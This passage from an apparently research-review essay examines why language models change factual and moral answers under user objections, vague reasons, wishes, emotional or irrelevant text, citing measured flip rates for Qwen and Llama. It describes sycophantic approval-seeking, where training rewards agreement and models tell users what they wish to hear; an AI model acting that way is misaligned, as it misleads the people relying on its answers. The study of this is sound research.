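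On factual questions, a remark that only has the form of an argument can be enough to change a model's answer. The "vague reasons" in the table were remarks that, for example, the relevant principle pointed to option B, without saying what the principle was. Qwen changed its answer 38.1% of the time after an objection alone and 72.1% of the time when the objection included a vague reason. Llama's rate rose from 84.7% to 89.7%. Models may not be good judges of moral arguments either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* rewarded a model for moral arguments that the model itself had rated highly. The model became more decisive and easier to sway, but its moral judgement did not improve.

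Some shifts occur without relevant evidence or pressure to agree. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that models facing a dilemma were less likely to choose the helpful action when given irrelevant unpleasant text, and more likely to when the irrelevant text was pleasant. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that induced emotions could reverse up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgements, with larger shifts in smaller models.

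### Evidence for a desire for approval

The approval account explains the shifts by how developers train models. Human raters and the models that stand in for them during training give higher ratings to answers that agree with the user, so training can reward agreement even when the user is wrong. This would explain why the user had more influence than a stranger in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues and by Atwell and colleagues.

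The best evidence for this account is the effect of wishes. "I'd be pleased if you said B" is no evidence that B is correct, yet such messages changed 58% to 83% of answers in the two open-weight models, depending on the model and question set. Qwen changed its answers more often in response to a wish than to a stated belief. The models may have taken the wish as an instruction, but that would still be compliance rather than updating. Shapira and colleagues did not report this test for the four frontier models, which may respond differently.

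The effect of the system prompt in the table also suggests that wishes and reasons influence models differently. When the prompt told Llama to check the user's claims, the rate at which it changed its answer fell from 57.7% to 4.3% after a wish, but only from 89.7% to 79.2% after a vague reason. Qwen showed the same contrast less strongly.

For values, the most useful test would set a user's belief against her wish. Anna might say she fears that skipping a wedding was wrong but hopes to hear that it was fine. A model that treats her opinion as evidence should judge her more harshly, while one that seeks her approval should reassure her. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva came close to this test by rewriting narrators' accounts of everyday disputes. Models blamed narrators more when the narrators criticised themselves, which fits both explanations,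 because blaming them also meant agreeing with them. But models also blamed narrators slightly more, by 1.9 percentage points, when the narrators defended themselves. Approval-seeking can't easily explain that increase, but a reader who distrusts excuses might well react the same way.
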